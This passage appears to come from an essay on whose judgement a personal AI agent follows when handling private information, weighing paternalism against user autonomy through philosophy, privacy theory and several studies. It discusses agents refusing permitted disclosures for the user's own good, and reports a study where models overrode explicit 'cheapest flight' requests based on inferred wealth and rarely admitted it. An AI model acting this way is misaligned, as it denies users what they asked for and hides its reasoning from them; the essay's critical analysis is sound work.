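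Estlund suggests that expertise can justify political authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. The comparison with politics has limits because a user can switch off her agent much more easily than a citizen can leave a country. But she can object to a refusal only if she knows about it.

### The paternalist's reply

Paternalists think it can be right to interfere with people's choices for their own good. A better premise for their view is that obeying a more reliable judge may be the best way for a person to do what she already has reason to do. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, treats this "service" argument, which draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, as the strongest case for obeying experts. For example, a walker crossing tidal sands in fog has every reason to stay out of the quicksand, and he does this more reliably by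 following a guide's directions than by trusting his own eyes.

Viehoff adds that obeying an expert works only if people can reliably tell who the expert is and what the expert's directions require. If that is as hard as judging the matter themselves, they gain nothing by obeying. A user could check her agent's warnings by ignoring some of them and seeing what happens. But if the agent blocks every disclosure it predicts she will regret, there will be no evidence of which ones she would have been glad she made.

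The argument also depends on there being a requirement to meet. Viehoff's premise concerns moral requirements, such as respecting other people's rights, and it isn't obvious that the woman breaks any by telling colleagues about her own breakdown. Raz's theory also requires that getting the answer right matter more than deciding for oneself, which clearly holds for quicksand but much less clearly for choosing whom to tell about one's own illness.

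Paternalism is easier to justify if the user has asked for the interference. Viehoff distinguishes obeying people because they are experts from choosing experts for a position whose authority comes from somewhere else. A user could tell her agent to wait until breakfast before sharing anything she writes about her health after midnight. She might trust the agent with this job because of its forecasting skill, but its authority would come from her instruction, which she could withdraw the next day.

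### The right to make mistakes

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force him to do something. But he allowed a passer-by to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man didn't want to fall into the river. If the danger was uncertain, Mill thought others should normally only warn him and let him cross.

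When Matt Robb pressed "Allow Always", he was like the man who doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe. The woman writing to her team, by contrast, knows what her message contains and who will read it. But if a client has joined the team's channel without her noticing, her agent should tell her before it posts anything. If the agent is only predicting how she will feel, it can mention the prediction and then do as she asks.

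Regret doesn't prove that she chose badly, either. She might regret speaking up after a month and be glad of it after a year, or regret the gossip and still think she was right to stop hiding. People also learn from their mistakes. Petronio and Child (2020), in *Conceptualization and Operationalization*, cite preliminary research in which people sometimes adjusted their privacy rules after a breach to avoid another. And if a company's agent may refuse her instructions for her own good, she will find it hard to tell when a refusal is meant to benefit the company instead.

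The paternalist can still say that the user's colleagues will never forget what they read. That is a good reason for a short delay, which lets her still choose either option, but a weaker one for a refusal. Even a delay has a downside if she wanted them to know before a meeting at ten.

Some evidence suggests that a warning with a reason can achieve much of what the paternalist wants. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 smartphone users in Britain and the United States whether various apps should have access to their location, contacts, camera and so on. OpenAI's GPT-4o decided on the same requests after reading a short statement of each person's preferences. The researchers then showed people some of its decisions and its reasons.

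In 326 cases the person had allowed access and the model had refused it. After reading the model's reason, people sided with the model in 60 per cent of these cases and with their original choice in 31 per cent, and were unsure in the rest. When the model had been more permissive than they were, they sided with it only 27 per cent of the time. So explaining a refusal often changed people's minds and still left the decision with them. A silent refusal would have gone against their considered view in about three cases out of ten. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have been persuasive without being right. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people may be harder to persuade when they want to tell their colleagues something.

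### A vague rule

Suppose the woman had instead written, "Be discreet about my health with people from work." A colleague who is also a close friend asks how she is, and the human resources office asks for a medical certificate. Her rule applies to both requests, but the agent can't tell from it what to disclose in either case. To defer to her judgement, the agent must first use its own to work out what she meant.

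The statements that Groschupp and colleagues collected had the same problem. People could write anything, from "I am very concerned about my privacy" to "I share location only for the purpose of navigation", and typically spent about eight minutes on it. Together, they then made 14,682 decisions. GPT-4o matched an individual's decisions 66.5 per cent of the time without the statements and 70.4 per cent with them. A model from the French company Mistral improved from 67.4 to 69.9 per cent.

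These averages are small, but the effect varied widely between people. Reading one person's statement raised a model's agreement with them by 55 percentage points, while reading another's lowered it by 33. Agreement tended to rise most for people who had strong views and acted on them, such as one who wrote that they granted every permission an app requested. Some of the people for whom it fell most had written permissive statements and then refused a lot, or the reverse. Longer statements helped only slightly, and it made no significant difference whether people filled in a form or talked to a chatbot that could ask follow-up questions. Newer models may interpret the statements better, but people may still not follow what they wrote.

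When a person's statement conflicts with their later choices, it isn't obvious which a faithful agent should follow. The agreement scores use the choices as the correct answers. But participants allowed 45 per cent of the requests that the researchers had picked for being unnecessary, such as those unrelated to the app's purpose. A model that refused such a request might have followed the person's rule more closely than the person did.

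Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested a way to set permissions without written rules. They asked roughly 200 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with tools for travel, banking, health and other purposes. For each item, people could choose "always share" or "never share", or they could allow or refuse sharing just once and be asked again next time. A model then predicted each person's "always" and "never" choices from their other choices, some personal details and the choices of similar people.

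The full model correctly predicted 85.1 per cent of people's choices. When limited to high-confidence predictions, it was right 94.4 per cent of the time but covered only 26 per cent of the requests. Without any of a person's past choices, its accuracy was 66.9 per cent, slightly worse than that of a program that shared everything, since 69 per cent of the permanent choices were "always share". The average accuracy also understates how much the errors matter, because the full model would have shared 15 per cent of the items that people had said never to share.

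Wu and colleagues tested the model only on permanent choices, but on average people gave a permanent answer to only about 45 per cent of requests. The test therefore left out the requests that people hadn't wanted to settle permanently. For those, the user has at least told the assistant to ask.

An agent can deal with a vague rule similarly, by proposing an interpretation. It might write, "I'll send HR the certificate without the diagnosis, and tell Priya you're feeling better. Is that right?" If the woman reads the question and agrees, her answer turns the agent's guess into her own declaration and gives the agent an example to apply next time.

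### A request for the cheapest flight

An agent can also understand a request and still give more weight to something it has inferred about the user. In September 2026, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues tested this with shopping in *Et Tu, Brute?*. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, to cover every combination of five attributes with two possible values each: wealth (rich or poor), job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood.

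Thirteen models acted as Alex's agent. They recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, 200 health insurance plans or 200 computer science doctoral programmes, with the same prices for everyone. In some versions the agent could look up Alex's attributes with a tool, and in others it could read the ten emails in Alex's inbox. One email, headed "Your Annual Tax Filing", mentioned $847,000 in capital gains if Alex was rich and $31,400 in wages if Alex was poor. Nobody told the agents to take wealth into account.

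The researchers subtracted the average price recommended to the 16 poor users from the average for the 16 rich ones. The table shows the difference for some of the models when they could look up all five attributes.

| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

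These averages combine four kinds of request, including one in which the user expressed no preference. Some of the difference may reflect good service, since a rich traveller who asks only for "a flight" might well like a more comfortable seat. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether such recommendations left users worse off.

This defence is much weaker when a user asks for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. Models rarely acknowledged that they had weighed the price against anything else. But the difference was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, so stating a wish removed most of the effect in those two models. The most striking evidence that agents override explicit wishes comes from one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

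A price limit brought the difference close to zero for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A number is harder to reinterpret than "cheapest", which a model might take to mean cheapest for someone with Alex's money. But even a number isn't a guarantee, as Robb found with his minimum price.

#### Hiding the information

When the researchers blocked access to Alex's finances, the difference in flight prices for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from $198 to $4. The study's design made this drop almost inevitable, so it is weak evidence that privacy controls would work for real people. The 32 users covered every combination of attributes, so half of the rich ones had low-paid jobs and half lived in poor neighbourhoods. This meant the other attributes gave no clue to Alex's wealth, whereas real people's jobs and addresses give plenty. Blocking the wrong attribute could also increase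 the difference in prices. When GPT-5.5 couldn't see Alex's job but could still see the finances, the difference in insurance prices grew from $122 to $171 a month.

Limiting how many emails the agent could read also backfired. Claude Opus 4.8's flight recommendations differed by $59 when it could open all ten emails and by $248 when it could open only two. The researchers suspect that agents with a tight limit concentrate on the financial emails, and Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both of those in 97 per cent of its two-email trials.

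#### From prices to secrets

No outsider learned how rich Alex was, so the study concerns how an agent uses information, not what it discloses. But an agent could treat a wish for secrecy the same way. Suppose a user tells her agent not to let her landlord know that she has changed jobs, and the agent has read her cheerful posts about the new one. The agent may correctly infer that she isn't embarrassed about the job, but she could have another reason for keeping it from her landlord, such as an upcoming rent review. Acting on an inference can also disclose it. If an agent asks an airline only about business-class seats, the airline can guess something about the user's income.

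An agent's inference is more legitimate when it helps the user get what she asked for. If the cheapest flight lands after the meeting in her calendar, the agent should tell her, because she presumably wants to attend. But if the agent decides that she can afford a better seat, it replaces the purpose of her request with another.

### A friend's illness

Daniel writes to a friend that he has multiple sclerosis. Some weeks later, the organiser of a hiking weekend asks the friend's agent why Daniel isn't coming. The friend has already told her agent that Daniel's illness is no big deal and that the agent can mention it.

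Daniel never dealt with the agent. Grantham-Philips quotes Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech, who points out that an agent reading its user's inbox also reads what friends and family sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that."

The communication scholar Sandra Petronio has developed a theory about what happens to confided information. In *Regulating the Privacy of Confidentiality*, Petronio and Reierson explain that people believe they own their private information and have the right to control it, and that anyone they confide in becomes a co-owner. The original owner doesn't feel he has given up control, and expects the confidant to have "fiduciary responsibilities", meaning duties like those of a trustee who looks after someone else's property.

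Ideally the two then agree on rules. According to Petronio and Child, these cover who else may know, how much the confidant may tell them, and how far she may use her own judgement. "Don't tell anybody" gives her almost no freedom, while "tell whoever you trust" gives her a lot. If people have no clear rules, or break them, the result is what Petronio calls turbulence. In a study cited by Petronio and Reierson, parents had told people about their child's medical condition, and other family members were the most likely to pass the news on without the parents' permission.

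The theory mainly describes what people believe and do. Daniel's belief that he owns the news doesn't prove that he does, and Petronio and Child report inconsistent findings on whether confidants follow the owner's rules. A First Look, the companion site to a communication textbook, says Petronio moves from description to prescription when she argues that co-owners need to negotiate rules. It adds that people may be more casual about a secret forced on them. The moral case for the friend's duty has to rest on other facts, mainly that Daniel told her because he trusted her and that he would suffer most of the harm.

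#### Can she call it harmless?

When the user says that the illness is no big deal, she could be predicting how the hikers would react or giving permission to tell them. Her prediction may be accurate, since she knows the hikers, and perhaps they would all be kind about it. But the permission isn't hers to give unless Daniel left the matter to her, just as a trustee can't give away a trust's money even if she is sure nobody will miss it. Treating her prediction as permission would repeat the expert/boss fallacy, with the user as the expert.

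If Daniel had said "tell whoever you trust", her judgement would count for much more. But he might not have meant to let her software choose, because he would have been relying on her tact. Daniel might accept a vague message about his illness, as many people in Guo and colleagues' study did, but the hiking organiser only needs to know that he can't make it.

Some information belongs to two people from the start. A woman who asks for leave to look after her mother has to tell her employer something about her mother's health, and the illness is part of her own life too. She can reasonably say that her mother is seriously ill without asking permission, though she probably doesn't need to name the disease.

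People already manage secrets for others who can't do it themselves. *Surrogate and Proxy Ownership* reports interviews with 35 people who made decisions for hospital patients unable to communicate. They in effect took over as owners of the patient's information, whereas confidants only share it. A personal agent also handles secrets on someone's behalf, but that person is its user, and no one is acting for Daniel in the conversation about the hike.

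### Four orders of precedence

A designer has to decide in advance whose judgement the agent will follow. Here is how four possible rules would handle the cases above:

| Rule | The breakdown | "Be discreet" | The cheapest flight | Daniel's illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's declaration always wins | Send the message | No answer until someone interprets the rule | Find the cheapest | Mention it |
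| Inference may tighten a declaration but never loosen it | Hold the message back | Choose the stricter reading | Find the cheapest | Keep it back if Daniel would probably mind |
| The law sets a floor | Send the message | Usually no answer | Usually no answer | Usually no answer between friends |
| The data subject has a veto | Send it, since she is the subject | She decides, once someone has interpreted the rule | Not a disclosure | Ask Daniel |

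#### The user's declaration always wins

This rule is the easiest to check, and it fully protects the right to make mistakes. But it also makes declarations binding when people didn't understand them. If Robb's "Allow Always" had been final, he would have had no grounds to complain about the buyer at his door. The rule also lets the user give away Daniel's secret by declaring it harmless.

#### Inference may only tighten

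Designers might prefer this rule because nobody can take back a disclosure. It would have stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash from treating Alex's wealth as permission to spend more. But it assumes that strictness never wrongs the user, and the woman who wants to tell her team about her breakdown would disagree. If the agent withheld that information, it would be overruling her just as much as if it had disclosed something against her wishes.

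Groschupp and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-4o allowed access only when it was completely confident, refused whenever it was more than 50 per cent confident, and passed every other request to the user. It would have decided 64 per cent of the requests and never allowed something the user had refused. But in 30 per cent of its decisions, it would have refused something the user had allowed.

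The absence of mistaken approvals is less impressive than it sounds. People refused about 56 per cent of all requests, which, combined with the model's error rates, implies that GPT-4o refused roughly 65 per cent. That is almost exactly the share it would have decided automatically in this setting, so nearly all of its automatic decisions must have been refusals. It therefore had little opportunity to approve anything by mistake, and the user would have to make almost every approval herself.

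In a milder version, the agent could tighten a declaration only by pausing to ask the user once, and the user's answer would stand. This would have the usual drawbacks of permission prompts.

#### The law sets a floor

A legal minimum is useful because a provider can't remove it with a cleverly worded button. Petronio and Reierson cite an American law on educational records that stops universities from telling parents an adult student's grades unless the student agrees, even if the parents feel entitled to know. But that law binds universities, not the student's friends. The GDPR has similar gaps because it exempts personal matters and makes an exception for explicit consent. So the law would rarely settle any of the four cases. A much stricter minimum might protect Daniel, but it could also prevent people from talking about their own illnesses.

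#### The data subject has a veto

A veto suits Daniel's case best and changes little when the user is talking about herself. But it requires the agent to ask, and an ordinary inbox mentions hundreds of people, most of whom would soon tire of questions from their friends' agents. Asking can also be awkward, since Daniel would learn from the question that people had been wondering why he wasn't coming.

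The more serious problem with a veto is that people sometimes need to disclose things about those who have hurt them. When a woman writes to a solicitor about her violent husband, the message is full of information about him. If he could veto sharing that information, he could stop her from getting help. A workable veto would need an exception for people protecting themselves, and somebody would have to judge when it applied.

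#### Combining the rules

A combination of rules works better than any single one. For information about the user alone, the agent could follow any clear instruction she gave knowing the relevant facts, and use inference only to interpret vague instructions and raise questions. For something she learned in confidence, the agent could start from the terms on which she was told. She could tighten those terms, but could loosen them only if the other person agreed or she needed to protect herself. The law would set a minimum level of protection for both kinds of information.

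The agent would then have to know whose information it is handling, and many facts concern more than one person. If the user tells a colleague that her marriage is ending, she is also revealing something about her husband. She hardly needs his permission for that. But if she explains that he is leaving because he has fallen in love with a man, part of that explanation is his to give, and her agent would have to work out which part.
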